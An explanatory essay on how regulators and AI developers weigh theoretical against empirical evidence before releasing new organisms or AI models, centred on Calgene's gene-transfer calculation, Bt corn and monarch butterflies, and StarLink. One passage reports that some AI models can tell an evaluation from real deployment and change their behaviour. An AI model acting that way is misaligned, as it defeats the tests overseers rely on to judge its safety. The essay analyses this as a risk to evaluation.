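# Theoretical and empirical evidence in decisions to release new organisms and AI models

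## What counts as theoretical and as empirical evidence?

A release decision is a decision to let a new organism or AI model out of its developer's containment, in whole or in stages. The most informative test of the risks is often the release itself, so the people who judge them beforehand rely on reasoning as well as observation, in proportions that vary widely from case to case. In May 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a biotechnology company, Calgene, to use a gene for antibiotic resistance in developing new tomatoes, cotton and oilseed rape. Some feared that gut bacteria might pick up the gene from a tomato. In *Secondary Direct Food Additives Permitted in Food for Human Consumption* (1994), the FDA dismissed that fear largely on the basis of a calculated rate of transfer. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI paused part of its work on an unreleased model, Astra.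 According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early tests had left the company unable to rule out that Astra could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. When they made these decisions, neither the FDA nor OpenAI had the observation that would have settled the question.

Theoretical evidence is a conclusion about risk drawn from mechanisms, general principles or calculation, without observing the organism or AI model itself. Modelling evidence is quantitative theoretical evidence whose results depend on stated assumptions and measured inputs. Empirical evidence consists of observations of the organism or AI model itself in the laboratory, in trials or after release.

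### Who decides, and whether they can take it back

Public agencies decide whether new organisms can be released. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) checks for harm to plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates crops that make their own pesticide. *Towards a more open debate about values in decision-making on agricultural biotechnology* (Devos, Sanvido and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes risk assessors, who estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk managers, who decide whether to accept it.

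AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Many have published voluntary safety frameworks, but few jurisdictions have begun to put risk management into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back voluntarily in 2026, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. But developers are losing some of this control. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

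How much anyone needs to know before a release depends on whether they can reverse it. Bt corn carries a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars. APHIS deregulated the first varieties outright, but the EPA gave them only conditional registrations. The National Research Council's *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002) credits that choice with keeping the crops under active oversight, so that the EPA could demand new data from the companies when a possible danger to butterflies came up in 1999. But a registration covers only seed on sale, and nobody can recall a gene that has already crossed into a wild plant or a neighbour's crop. Similarly, a company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may have downloaded.

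Staged release produces observations before the irreversible step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give the model's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to a wider group of defenders. The initial decision then depends less on reasoning, provided that any harm appears quickly enough to be seen in the early stages.

### A scale of evidence

Evidence about a release varies in how closely it relates to the organism or model being released. The table lists the kinds of evidence from the least to the most closely related, with an example of each.

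| Kind of evidence | For an organism | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Digestion breaks down DNA | A model with no network connection cannot attack a distant machine |
| Worst-case calculation | Gene uptake in the gut, with every unknown set against safety | Damage if every attempt at misuse succeeded |
| Calibrated model | Forecast of how fast insects evolve resistance to a crop's toxin | Forecast of a new model's abilities from the scores of earlier ones |
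| Test on a stand-in | Uptake of DNA by a related bacterium | Test of a smaller model from the same family |
| Contained test of the thing itself | Greenhouse or laboratory study | Hacking tasks inside an isolated computer system |
| Field trial | Plots with barriers against escape | Access for selected testers |
| Monitoring after release | Surveys of fields and wild relatives | Records of use and misuse |

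A test on a stand-in for the organism or model provides empirical evidence about the stand-in, but applying the result to the organism or model itself requires an inference.

The table does not rank evidence by quality. A regulator can learn more from a calculation with well-measured inputs than from a field trial too small to detect an effect. The National Research Council's committee counted theoretical modelling among the scientifically rigorous methods, alongside controlled experiments and epidemiology (the statistical study of harm in populations). It placed panels of outside experts lower and the personal judgement of regulatory staff lower still, but noted that staff judgement was the most widely used method.

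Most files combine several of these kinds of evidence. *GEnZ explorer*, a paper on a tool for comparing farming climates, describes how assessors gather published papers, other regulators' opinions, food-safety data and results from abroad before asking for new experiments on a modified crop. The tomato file, for example, relies on the general principle that heat destroys the DNA in ketchup, and on Calgene's measurements of how much DNA survives digestion in simulated stomach and intestinal fluids. For the rate of uptake by gut bacteria, Calgene borrowed a figure from certain *Streptococcus* species, because nobody knew of a gut species able to take up loose DNA. It is therefore better to examine each step of the argument separately, asking what it rests on and whether the conclusion survives if it fails, than to ask whether the FDA relied on theory or on data.

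### Two meanings of transfer

The word "transfer" is confusing in this literature because it is used for both genes and results. Horizontal gene transfer is the movement of genetic material into another organism by a route other than inheritance from a parent, as when a bacterium takes up DNA from a dead plant. Gene flow is the movement of genes into related populations by interbreeding, usually through pollen. Gene flow is common, and crops have crossed with wild relatives to produce serious weeds, such as the weed beets of Europe. Horizontal transfer from plants is extremely rare by comparison, though not on an evolutionary timescale. The National Research Council cites work indicating that flowering plants acquired one mitochondrial gene through hundreds of separate transfers over ten million years.

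Data transportability is the use of test results from one place, version or product to judge another. *Transportability of confined field trial data for environmental risk assessment* (Garcia-Alonso, Hendley and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea for modified crops, so that a company need not repeat in every country a trial it has already run in a similar climate. Ten years later regulators had not widely adopted it, according to *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* (Nakai, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Both papers have authors from seed companies, which would save money by it. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but someone should check each time its theoretical premise that the two places are alike in whatever matters to the risk.

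AI developers rely on the same kind of premise whenever they use a model's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in use. The premise is less secure for AI than in agronomy. A maize plant does not behave differently because it is in a trial, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some AI models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

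### Hazard, exposure and consequence

A hazard is something with the potential to do harm. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and whatever it could harm. Consequence is how bad the result would be. In the simplest formulation the three multiply:

risk = (chance of exposure) × (chance of harm, given exposure) × (size of the harm)

With Bt corn, the hazard is a toxin that kills caterpillars, exposure depends on how much pollen lands on the leaves they eat, and the consequence is the drop in butterfly numbers the next year. Because these terms are multiplied to give the risk, a very small value for any one of them can be enough to argue that the risk is low. A developer that restricts who may use a dangerous model tries to reduce exposure but leaves the model's dangerous ability in place.

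People often present hazard or exposure alone as if it were risk. Devos and colleagues criticise studies that claim to find a risk from a modified plant when they have shown only that it could harm something under some conditions, or only that something comes into contact with it. The same mistake can favour release if people treat a harmless result at one dose as evidence of low risk without estimating the dose in the field.

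What counts as harm depends on what the law protects or the public wants protected. An ecologist can measure a decline in weeds under a new crop, but science alone can't determine whether that decline is damage to biodiversity or good farming. Devos and colleagues argue that much of the European dispute over modified crops is about what to protect, and that more research will not end it. They point out that in the twelve years after the EU revised its rules in 2001, it approved only one modified plant for cultivation, a potato, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found nothing in member states' objections that overturned its assessments. The lead author worked for EFSA, so this is one party's account. Still, experiments probably could not have satisfied people who disagreed about what to protect.

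### Burden of proof and the two errors

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, so two assessors with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions. Under US food law, the company must show that an additive is safe. The standard, from a 1958 congressional report, is "proof of a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and it does not require proof beyond all possible doubt. A 1992 White House policy reversed the burden for releases of modified organisms into the environment by telling agencies to exercise oversight only on evidence that the risk was unreasonable. Under that policy, missing data favours release. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, missing data counts against release. One common form of the precautionary principle similarly holds that ignorance about a risk is no reason to delay reducing it.

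A release decision can err by allowing something harmful, or by withholding something safe or restricting it more than necessary. The people harmed by the second error are harder to see. They include the farmer who doesn't get the better seed and the security engineer whose legitimate work a safeguard blocks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more of this friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Shifting the burden of proof makes one error less likely but the other more likely, and only better evidence reduces both.

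An ordinary field experiment starts from the hypothesis that the modified plant and its conventional counterpart do not differ, and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject it. A small or noisy trial will rarely reject that hypothesis, so a weak trial makes it easier for the plant to pass. The National Research Council warned of this kind of false negative, in which experimenters use a design that can detect only a very large risk and then report no risk. The remedy is to state before the trial how large an effect it could detect. People also make the opposite mistake of treating a statistically significant difference between two plants as evidence of harm, when the difference may be harmless.

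### Why clean tests cannot settle rare risks

Even a good test cannot rule out failures that are rare enough. If a harmful failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For small *p*, the answer is very nearly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

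After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, ten million uses after general release would result in about 10,000 failures. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a run of 3,000 trials would show no failures about three times in four.

The trials must also be independent, and they seldom are. Three thousand plants in one field grow in the same soil and weather, and three thousand variations on one request to an AI model may all test for the same weakness and miss a similar one. The effective number of trials is then smaller than the number run, sometimes much smaller.

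The best reason to use theory is that it can support estimates that would take too many trials to establish by testing alone. Suppose that harm requires three separate events, and tests show that each has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the events are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is at most one in a billion. Direct testing would take about three billion trials without harm to support the same figure.

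### What theory leaves out

That one in a billion applies only to the route that somebody thought of. Engineers set out such reasoning in a fault tree, which starts from a given harm and traces back through its possible causes. Where several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several would be enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does *not* happen and subtracts the product from one. Both rules assume that the events are independent, and both in effect give any route missing from the tree a probability of zero. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that the analysts have missed a route by which harm is likely, it far outweighs the one in a billion, and refining the known branches will not reduce it.

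The National Research Council called this the most serious weakness of the method, and Bt corn is an example. APHIS had deregulated five types of it by the end of 1998. Assessors knew that the toxin killed caterpillars of certain moths and butterflies, and had found that no endangered species fed on corn. In May 1999 a short paper in *Nature* reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars died more often when they ate milkweed leaves that the researchers had dusted with Bt corn pollen. Assessors had not thought through the possibility that pollen would drift onto another plant that the insects do eat. Later fieldwork found the danger negligible for the types that dominated the market, but the pollen of one early type was more than ten times as toxic, and that type might have become the popular one.

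Analysts are more likely to find such routes with an event tree, which works forwards from the release instead of backwards from a named harm. An analyst who follows the toxin wherever it goes will reach both the pollen and the roots. The roots leak the toxin into the soil, where it can remain active for more than nine months. But the analyst can follow only processes that somebody already understands.

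Observation can reveal a mechanism that no one had proposed, if someone is looking for effects. By 2002 American farmers had planted tens of millions of hectares of genetically modified crops, and supporters cited the lack of visible damage as evidence of safety. The National Research Council's committee called this claim nonscientific because nobody had been monitoring those fields for environmental effects.

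## Can a calculation replace data on gene transfer?

Calgene's Flavr Savr tomato carried a bacterial gene that had no benefit for the people who ate it. Inserting DNA into plant cells usually fails, and the few cells that take it up look like all the others. To find them, Calgene attached a gene from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to the gene it wanted. The bacterial gene makes an enzyme that disables the antibiotic kanamycin, so when Calgene grew the cells in kanamycin, only those with the new DNA survived. The bacterial gene, known as a selectable marker, had no further use once the surviving cells had grown into plants, but it remained in the tomatoes.

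One fear was that the enzyme in a fresh tomato would disable a patient's dose of kanamycin, or of the related drug neomycin. Calgene responded with a calculation and an experiment, which the FDA reviewed in its rule of 23 May 1994. Simulated stomach acid quickly destroyed the enzyme, but the enzyme survived in neutralised fluid, which imitates the stomach of a patient on acid-reducing drugs. However, the enzyme needs ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, to disable the antibiotic, and food contains little ATP. Calgene calculated that a patient who took a low dose with plenty of ATP-rich food would lose at most 1.5% of the drug. It also left kanamycin in extract from the modified tomatoes for four hours and found no significant loss.

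The other fear was that bacteria in the gut or soil would take up the gene itself and resistance would spread to strains that cause disease. Here Calgene had a calculation but no experiment measuring the rate of transfer.

### From a tomato to a resistant bacterium

For a gut bacterium to become resistant in this way, the gene has to survive digestion, enter the bacterium and join its chromosome.

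Calgene measured how well DNA survives digestion. After ten minutes in simulated stomach fluid and ten more in simulated intestinal fluid, 99.9% of the tomato DNA was in pieces shorter than 1,000 base pairs (the units of DNA length). The marker gene is about 1,000 base pairs long, so only about 0.1% of the DNA was in pieces long enough to hold it. That figure probably overstates the share of intact copies, because a piece of exactly that length would contain the whole gene only if the cuts fell at the gene's two ends.

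Some bacteria can absorb loose DNA from their surroundings, which biologists call natural transformation. None of the gut species known at the time could do this, but Calgene assumed that every microbe in the gut did so at the rate taken from *Streptococcus*.

DNA joins a bacterial chromosome much more easily if it matches a stretch already there, because the cell can exchange one for the other through homologous recombination. Calgene expected no match between the inserted DNA and the DNA of gut bacteria, so it used the much lower rate at which unmatched DNA joins a chromosome. To estimate the dose, it assumed that a person eats more fresh tomatoes than 89% of the population and that each plant cell contains ten copies of the gene.

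The result was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ transformed bacteria per day. Bacteria also become resistant to kanamycin by mutation, at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per replication. The FDA concluded that for every 300,000 bacteria that became resistant by mutation, the tomato would add at most one. A similar calculation for plant debris in fields suggested that crop DNA would transform at most one bacterium for every 10 million soil bacteria already resistant to kanamycin.

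### Checking the arithmetic

The ratio is correct, with some rounding:

10⁻⁹ ÷ (3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 333,000

The mutation rate is per replication and the transfer rate is per day, but this mismatch doesn't change the conclusion. If gut bacteria divide four times a day rather than once, mutation produces four times as many resistant bacteria, and the ratio rises to about 1.3 million. If they divide only once in ten days, it falls to about 33,000.

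The rule also leaves unclear whether 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ is a rate per bacterium or per person. The comparison with the mutation rate makes sense only if both are per bacterium. A human gut holds roughly 40 trillion bacteria, so at that rate per bacterium, a heavy tomato eater would acquire one transformed bacterium about every eight days, along with some 40,000 new mutants at each round of division. In a country of 250 million such people, there would be about 30 million transfers a day. Calgene chose pessimistic assumptions for its calculation, but these numbers show that transfer can happen even when the rate per bacterium is tiny.

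Calgene's calculation was also not a worst case in every respect. The inserted DNA included part of an *E. coli* gene, so *E. coli* in the gut does have matching DNA. The FDA discounted this because *E. coli* does not take up loose DNA under gut conditions. But Calgene had assumed, for the sake of the calculation, that all gut microbes take it up. To be consistent, it should have given *E. coli* the higher rate for matching DNA.

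Later estimates indicate how much this matters. *Horizontal gene transfer from genetically modified plants* (Philips, Martin-Avila and Robold, 2022) gives a rate of transfer from plant material to bacteria of 7 × 10⁻²³ per cell with no matching DNA, and 7 × 10⁻¹³ with short matches. The second figure is more than 200 times Calgene's supposed maximum, although the units again differ slightly. The table shows how much of the margin would remain after this and two other errors, assuming that bacteria divide once a day and transfers increase in proportion to the surviving DNA.

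| Error in the calculation | Transfer rate | Mutations for each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 330,000 |
| Plants carry 100 copies of the gene per cell, not 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 33,000 |
| Bacteria have short matching sequences | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,400 |
| Digestion destroys no DNA at all | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 330 |

No single error in the table reverses the result. All three together would, with about seven transfers for each mutation.

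### Rare transfer and common resistance

The FDA's two arguments fail in different circumstances. The rarity argument, that the gene will almost never move from plant to bacterium, can fail if DNA travels by a route the analyst doesn't know about or if a barrier is weaker than the analyst believes. The smaller the calculated rate, the more likely it is that any real danger comes from a mistake in the argument.

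The background argument is that even if the gene moves, it will add nothing noticeable to existing resistance. Scientists can check this by counting resistant bacteria in people and in soil. If one gut bacterium in a thousand already resists kanamycin, each person carries 40 billion resistant bacteria. With all three errors in the table at once, a heavy tomato eater would gain about 280,000 transformed bacteria a day, or 0.0007% of that number. If Calgene had underestimated transfer in the soil a thousandfold, bacteria transformed by crop DNA would still make up only one in 10,000 of the resistant population there.

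The background argument is weaker when it compares gene transfer with mutation than when it compares it with existing resistance. A bacterium passes a mutation mainly to its own descendants, whereas a resistance gene can also spread to other bacteria. The comparison with existing resistance avoids this problem because the marker gene came from bacteria, which already carry and exchange copies of it.

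A more serious objection is that one resistant bacterium produced by a rare transfer can multiply if the patient takes an antibiotic that kills its competitors. The FDA's *Use of Antibiotic Resistance Marker Genes in Transgenic Plants* (1998) reports that experts the agency consulted in 1996 and 1997 raised this possibility. The argument from background resistance still holds for kanamycin, because the drug would also favour bacteria that were already resistant, so newly resistant bacteria would remain about the same share of all resistant ones. Doctors also seldom gave kanamycin or neomycin by mouth, and did so mostly before bowel surgery or in severe liver disease. But if hardly any bacteria already resisted a drug, a single transfer could matter a great deal, and the only argument left would be that transfers are rare.

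### Should Calgene have done the experiment?

The FDA received 47 comments on Calgene's original request, most of them favourable. One critic complained of "arm chair calculations" extrapolated from other organisms in other circumstances, and wanted the company to measure gene transfer from plant debris to soil bacteria. The agency replied that Calgene's figures were already worst-case estimates and that it would not be useful "to attempt to measure that which is too small to measure".

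This reply is partly circular, because it relies on the calculation that the critic distrusted to show that the rate was too small to measure. An experiment could have detected a rate thousands of times higher and so revealed a route that Calgene had missed, although finding no transfer could not have confirmed a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. However, the background argument did not need a precise rate, so the experiment was unlikely to change the decision on this gene.

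Another commenter said that food safety should rest on carefully gathered empirical evidence. The FDA answered that its assessment did, citing the enzyme's structure, its low level in food, its digestibility and its inability to interfere with antibiotics. This is a fair answer about the enzyme, but it leaves out the gene. Calgene had measured the gene's digestion but not its uptake.

The FDA's Food Advisory Committee discussed the tomato in April 1994 and judged gene transfer highly unlikely. But some members were uneasy about the same marker in other widely grown crops and feared that companies would take approval of the tomato as general permission, so they asked for case-by-case review. The FDA agreed and limited its rule to tomatoes, cotton and oilseed rape. Cotton and oilseed rape are also widely grown, however, and the committee had focused on the tomato. The agency replied that it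 had itself examined gene transfer for all three crops.

Planting a thousand times more land gives a thousand times more chances of gene transfer, which weakens any claim that transfer will never happen. But it does not change the ratio of transformed to already resistant bacteria in each field, so it has little effect on the argument that resistant bacteria are already common there.

### What later experiments found

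The closest later test of Calgene's soil estimate is a study of modified grapevines carrying the same marker gene, also called *nptII*. According to a review by Philips and colleagues, researchers examined the soil six years after planting and found similar levels of resistant bacteria under modified and ordinary vines. The review found no published evidence that any modified plant had passed a gene to soil bacteria under field conditions. Its three authors work for Australia's gene technology regulator, which licenses such crops, but other researchers did the experiments they cite.

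The grapevine result directly supports the background argument, which predicts no noticeable rise in resistance, but it is much weaker evidence that transfer is rare. If one in 10 million resistant soil bacteria had acquired its gene from a plant, researchers would have to examine about 30 million resistant bacteria for a 95% chance of finding one that had. The experts who advised the FDA had foreseen this difficulty and recommended looking for DNA sequences unique to the plant's copy of the gene, in places where a lot of modified plant material accumulates.

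Laboratory work shows that plant DNA breaks down quickly but not completely. In one experiment that Philips and colleagues describe, researchers kept modified tobacco in tubes of soil for about four years. The number of fragments of its resistance gene fell more than 10,000-fold in the first two weeks and about another tenfold over the rest of the experiment. The researchers also exposed *Acinetobacter* bacteria, engineered to contain matching sequences, to DNA extracted from the soil. When the tubes contained purified plant DNA, the bacteria acquired the gene from samples taken at the start but not from later ones. In a separate study, researchers still detected DNA from modified sugar beet in soil two years after farmers shredded and discarded the crop.

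Feeding experiments have also failed to find transfer to gut bacteria. Philips and colleagues cite studies in rats, chickens, pigs and calves. Researchers also found no transfer in caterpillars fed on modified tobacco, although partly digested leaf in their droppings suggested that their gut bacteria could reach intact DNA. A comment on Calgene's original request objected that the company could not guarantee its limit of ten gene copies per cell. The FDA answered in its 1994 rule that much higher numbers would not change the outcome. Researchers later tested tobacco with about 7,000 copies per cell and found no sign of a higher transfer rate.

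Digestion proved less complete than the 1994 account suggested. In a mouse study that the FDA noted in 1998, viral DNA survived digestion, reached other organs and could join the animals' own DNA. Philips and colleagues report that fragments of food DNA commonly enter the human bloodstream, though they are hard to detect after a day. These fragments are usually too short to make a working protein, and a follow-up study found no transfer to the reproductive cells of mice that ate modified DNA daily over eight generations.

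Philips and colleagues also write that horizontal gene transfer in general may have been underestimated, especially past transfers among animals, plants and other complex organisms, which better sequencing now reveals. In one grass, for example, scientists had identified two genes acquired from other species, and later found 57 more by comparing it with 146 other grasses. This shows that scientists may miss transfers because they lack the tools to detect them, which is a reason not to rest a decision on rarity alone. It is not evidence that crops pass genes to bacteria more often than Calgene calculated, because these transfers accumulated over evolutionary time.

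### How EFSA reasons about transfer

EFSA assesses gene transfer without estimating a rate. For its assessments, a company compares the DNA inserted into the crop with known microbial DNA to see whether a bacterium would have the matching sequences needed for homologous recombination. Arpaia, Christiaens and colleagues (2020) explain in *Biosafety of GM Crop Plants Expressing dsRNA* that genetic engineers often use control sequences from bacteria to switch a gene on or mark its end, and that these may provide the match. Under EFSA's guidance, the assessment also covers which bacteria the plant material will come into contact with, how long the material persists, whether antibiotics are present that would favour a transformed bacterium, and how common the gene already is.

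*Assessment of genetically modified cotton GHB614 × LLCotton25 × MON 15985* (Naegeli, Birch and colleagues, 2018) shows how EFSA's expert panel applied this approach. Bayer wanted to import a cotton that combined three modified lines, but not to grow it in Europe. The panel therefore mainly considered bacteria in the guts and manure of animals fed on the cotton, and seed spilled in transport. One of the lines, MON 15985, contains the same kanamycin-resistance gene as Calgene's tomato. The panel had concluded earlier that this gene was more likely than usual to transfer from MON 15985 to bacteria, and new sequence data confirmed that judgement. But it considered the cotton "highly unlikely" to make the gene more common in the environment. It called transfer from the combined cotton "unlikely, but theoretically possible" and found no safety concern.

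The panel accepted that one barrier was lower than usual and relied on the background argument. It did not treat matching sequences alone as decisive. A second line, LLCotton25, also contains a bacterial control sequence of the kind Arpaia and colleagues describe, but the panel found no increased likelihood of transfer from it.

Leaving out a rate avoids the false precision of Calgene's 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but it also makes the conclusion harder to test. Readers cannot tell how large an error would overturn it, as they can with the 1994 figures.

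### Drugs that doctors cannot replace

In its 1998 draft guidance, the FDA treated transfer from plants as a remote possibility for every marker gene. But it still advised developers not to use genes for resistance to an antibiotic that is the only treatment for some condition, such as vancomycin for certain staphylococcal infections. If the rarity of transfer had been enough to make a marker acceptable, vancomycin resistance would have been as acceptable as kanamycin resistance.

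The agency asked developers to consider whether the antibiotic is medically important, how often doctors use it, whether patients take it by mouth and whether alternatives exist. It also asked them to consider whether conditions around the bacteria would favour resistant strains, and how common resistance already is. Kanamycin does well on all these criteria. Other drugs do well on only some, and the experts disagreed about which criteria matter most. Some named tetracycline as a critical antibiotic, while others would have listed the tetracycline-resistance gene as an acceptable marker because so many bacteria already resist the drug. Some also objected to adding any resistance genes to the environment, because they feared it would shorten the four or five years that usually pass between a new antibiotic's first use and the appearance of resistance in hospitals.

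The experts also disagreed about experiments. One developer had mixed DNA from a modified corn with *E. coli* prepared to absorb it, and reported no transfer above a frequency of 1 in 6.8 × 10¹⁹. The FDA did not explain the unit. A litre of dense culture holds only about 10¹² bacteria, so the figure can't be a simple count of cells tested. Some experts found the result reassuring, because transfer should be easiest under such conditions. Others gave it little weight, because a single laboratory strain is very different from the mixture of species in a gut or a field. One proposal was to use laboratory tests for minor antibiotics and animal studies for important ones.

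European regulators were stricter about marker genes. According to Philips and colleagues, EFSA sorts these genes into three groups by how common they are in the environment and how important the corresponding antibiotic is in human and veterinary medicine. A 2001 EU directive also called for phasing out marker genes with adverse effects on health or the environment.

MON 15985 shows why each gene needs its own assessment. Besides the kanamycin resistance gene, this cotton contains a gene for resistance to streptomycin and spectinomycin, left over from an early stage of development. That gene has a bacterial switch, so it is inactive in the cotton, as Naegeli and colleagues note. However, a bacterium that acquired it intact could probably use it at once. Kanamycin is scarce outside hospitals, but the experts who advised the FDA pointed out that growers spray streptomycin on fruit trees, where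 it would favour any bacterium that carried the gene.

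## What happened when regulators inferred that exposure would be small?

Between 1995 and 2001, the EPA registered 13 genetically modified crops that made their own pesticide or resisted a virus. It had no codified list of the data companies had to supply, so its staff decided case by case what to ask for. Murphy and Krimsky (2003), in *Implicit precaution, scientific inference, and indirect evidence*, examined the agency's assessments, rulings and policy documents to find out what evidence it had relied on. Most of the crops contained a Bt toxin, and the table lists the main questions the EPA asked about those.

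| Question | Evidence the EPA used |
|---|---|
| Does the toxin poison people? | Mice fed one very large dose, and decades of farmers spraying Bt |
| Could it cause an allergy? | Tests of whether acid and heat destroy the protein, and comparison with known allergens |
| How much toxin does the plant make? | Measurements in greenhouses or fields |
| Does the toxin harm other animals? | Laboratory feeding tests on a few species |
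| How long does it last in soil? | Laboratory measurements of decay |
| Will the crop become a weed? | No required data, and an assumption that an unrelated gene does not make a tame crop weedy |
| Will the gene enter wild relatives? | Mainly published work on which plants interbreed and where they grow |
| Will soil bacteria take up the gene? | Published work |

The agency measured the toxin in the plant and its decay in soil, but it mostly relied on reasoning to predict where the plant, its pollen and its genes would spread.

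The EPA often had little choice but to rely on inference. Nobody may feed people a pesticide to see whether it harms them, and an allergy appears only after an unpredictable number of exposures. The agency could not test every species that might eat a corn plant, and it planned for resistant pests using an ecological model that nobody could fully check until resistance appeared. But Murphy and Krimsky also found that the agency sometimes chose inference when experiments were possible.

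Relying on inference isn't always a fault. Before registering a potato that resists a virus, the EPA documented that cultivated potatoes form no viable natural hybrids with any wild relative in the United States, so it would have learned very little more from a trial of gene flow. The agency could also have asked for less data on Bt toxins, which farmers had sprayed since 1961 with no confirmed allergy, but it required new data on the toxins in plants because companies had slightly altered the genes. Murphy and Krimsky call the approach tacitly precautionary. Environmental Defense, a campaign group that wanted stricter rules for Bt corn, funded their work, which makes the favourable part of their verdict more persuasive.

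### Tests that could find only large effects

Some of the experiments were also weak. The ecologist Michelle Marvier examined a selection of the tests companies had submitted on non-target organisms (species the toxin is not meant to kill). None could have detected a 20% difference in survival between animals that ate the toxin and those that did not, and only one in five could have detected a 50% difference. Her analysis covers few tests, and Murphy and Krimsky cite it as an unpublished observation.

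If 90% of untreated insects survive the test, a standard calculation shows that a company would need about 70 insects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival to 72%, which is a fifth lower. About 15 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 45%.

The EPA partly addressed this problem by testing animals with 10 to 100 times the amount of toxin it expected them to encounter in the field. If harm rises with dose, an effect too small to notice at a hundred times the field dose should be even smaller in the field, so a test with few animals can still be good evidence.

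However, this answer depends on the estimate of exposure. If a caterpillar eats twenty times as much toxin as the agency expected, a test at ten times the expected dose uses only half of what the caterpillar eats outdoors. The agency also chose which species to test based on expected exposure. It assumed that only animals feeding on living or decaying plant tissue would meet the toxin, and before 1999 it mostly chose representatives such as the beneficial insects common in farm fields. Each Bt toxin typically kills only some species within one order of insects, so a honeybee's response to a high dose is almost no evidence of how a butterfly would respond.

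### Monarch butterflies

When the EPA registered the first Bt corn in 1995, it accepted that the toxin could affect moths and butterflies other than the pests, based on what scientists already knew about the range of insects it affects. But it assumed that most of their populations would not be exposed to enough of the toxin to be harmed. It also drew an analogy with forestry, where crews had sprayed Bt from aircraft against gypsy moths, and other moths and butterflies had declined briefly and then recovered.

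After a 1999 laboratory study in which monarch caterpillars died on leaves dusted with Bt pollen, the public no longer accepted the assumption that exposure would be small. That December, the agency asked the corn companies for new laboratory and field data. The companies and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid for research grants, which a committee with members from the USDA, universities, industry and environmental groups awarded on scientific merit. The researchers had published their results by October 2001, so experiments could have answered the question in about two years if anyone had asked it in 1995.

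Researchers found that monarch caterpillars were extremely unlikely to encounter a hazardous concentration of pollen on all but 2% of the land planted with Bt corn, and concluded that the effect on monarch populations was negligible. The EPA renewed the Bt corn registrations for seven years.

Some of the scientists who took part disagreed over anthers, the parts of the flower that hold the pollen. Anther fragments were toxic to the caterpillars in laboratory tests. One group sent the EPA unpublished data showing that anthers were common on milkweed plants in cornfields, and argued that the funded studies could have underestimated the danger because nobody had checked whether caterpillars ate the anthers there. Another participant replied that only the process of collecting pollen breaks anthers into pieces small enough for caterpillars to eat. Researchers could test both claims simply by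 watching caterpillars on milkweed in a flowering cornfield. The disagreement was still unresolved when the EPA renewed the registrations, which is one reason a conditional registration suited the case.

The EPA's inference proved correct, though partly for a reason it had not given in 1995. It had argued that little toxin would reach the butterflies, but the result also depended on farmers' choice of corn. Event 176, the early type whose pollen was far more toxic, never dominated the market, and its makers had given up their registrations by the end of 2001.

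### Corn approved only for animals

StarLink corn contained a Bt toxin called Cry9C, which had never been used in a commercial spray, so the EPA had no history of safe use to draw on. The protein resisted digestion in simulated stomach fluid, as many food allergens do, and another biochemical test for allergens was inconclusive. The EPA refused to infer safety from the fact that nobody had ever shown a Bt protein to cause an allergy. Murphy and Krimsky call this kind of inference the "principle of ignorance", since it treats a lack of evidence as reassuring when no one has made much effort to find any. In 1998 the agency allowed StarLink in animal feed but not in human food.

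Because the hazard was unresolved, safety now depended on keeping exposure low, which required farmers, grain elevators and millers to separate StarLink from other corn that looks just like it. They failed to do so, and in the autumn of 2000 StarLink DNA turned up in several food products. Some consumers reported allergic reactions.

The EPA's scientific advisers concluded that the amount in the food supply was extremely low but that the protein posed a moderate risk of being an allergen. New data from the manufacturer, Aventis, did not settle the matter. Exposure was small in the sense that people ate very little of the protein, but the EPA had approved the corn on the basis that they would eat none, and it could not identify a safe dose. In July 2001 it refused Aventis a temporary limit that would have made the traces legal. It also stopped approving crops solely for animal feed if it thought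 they posed an unacceptable risk to people.

The agency's inference that exposure would be small was wrong. Better toxicology would not have prevented the mistake, because the agency could not have learned from any test of the protein how carefully people would handle grain.

### Bentgrass pollen on the wind

Creeping bentgrass is a fine grass used on golf greens. Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto engineered a variety to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, sold as Roundup, so that greenkeepers could kill weeds without harming the grass. The plant is hard to contain because it lives for years, spreads by runners, has tiny seeds, relies on wind for pollination and crosses with several wild grasses.

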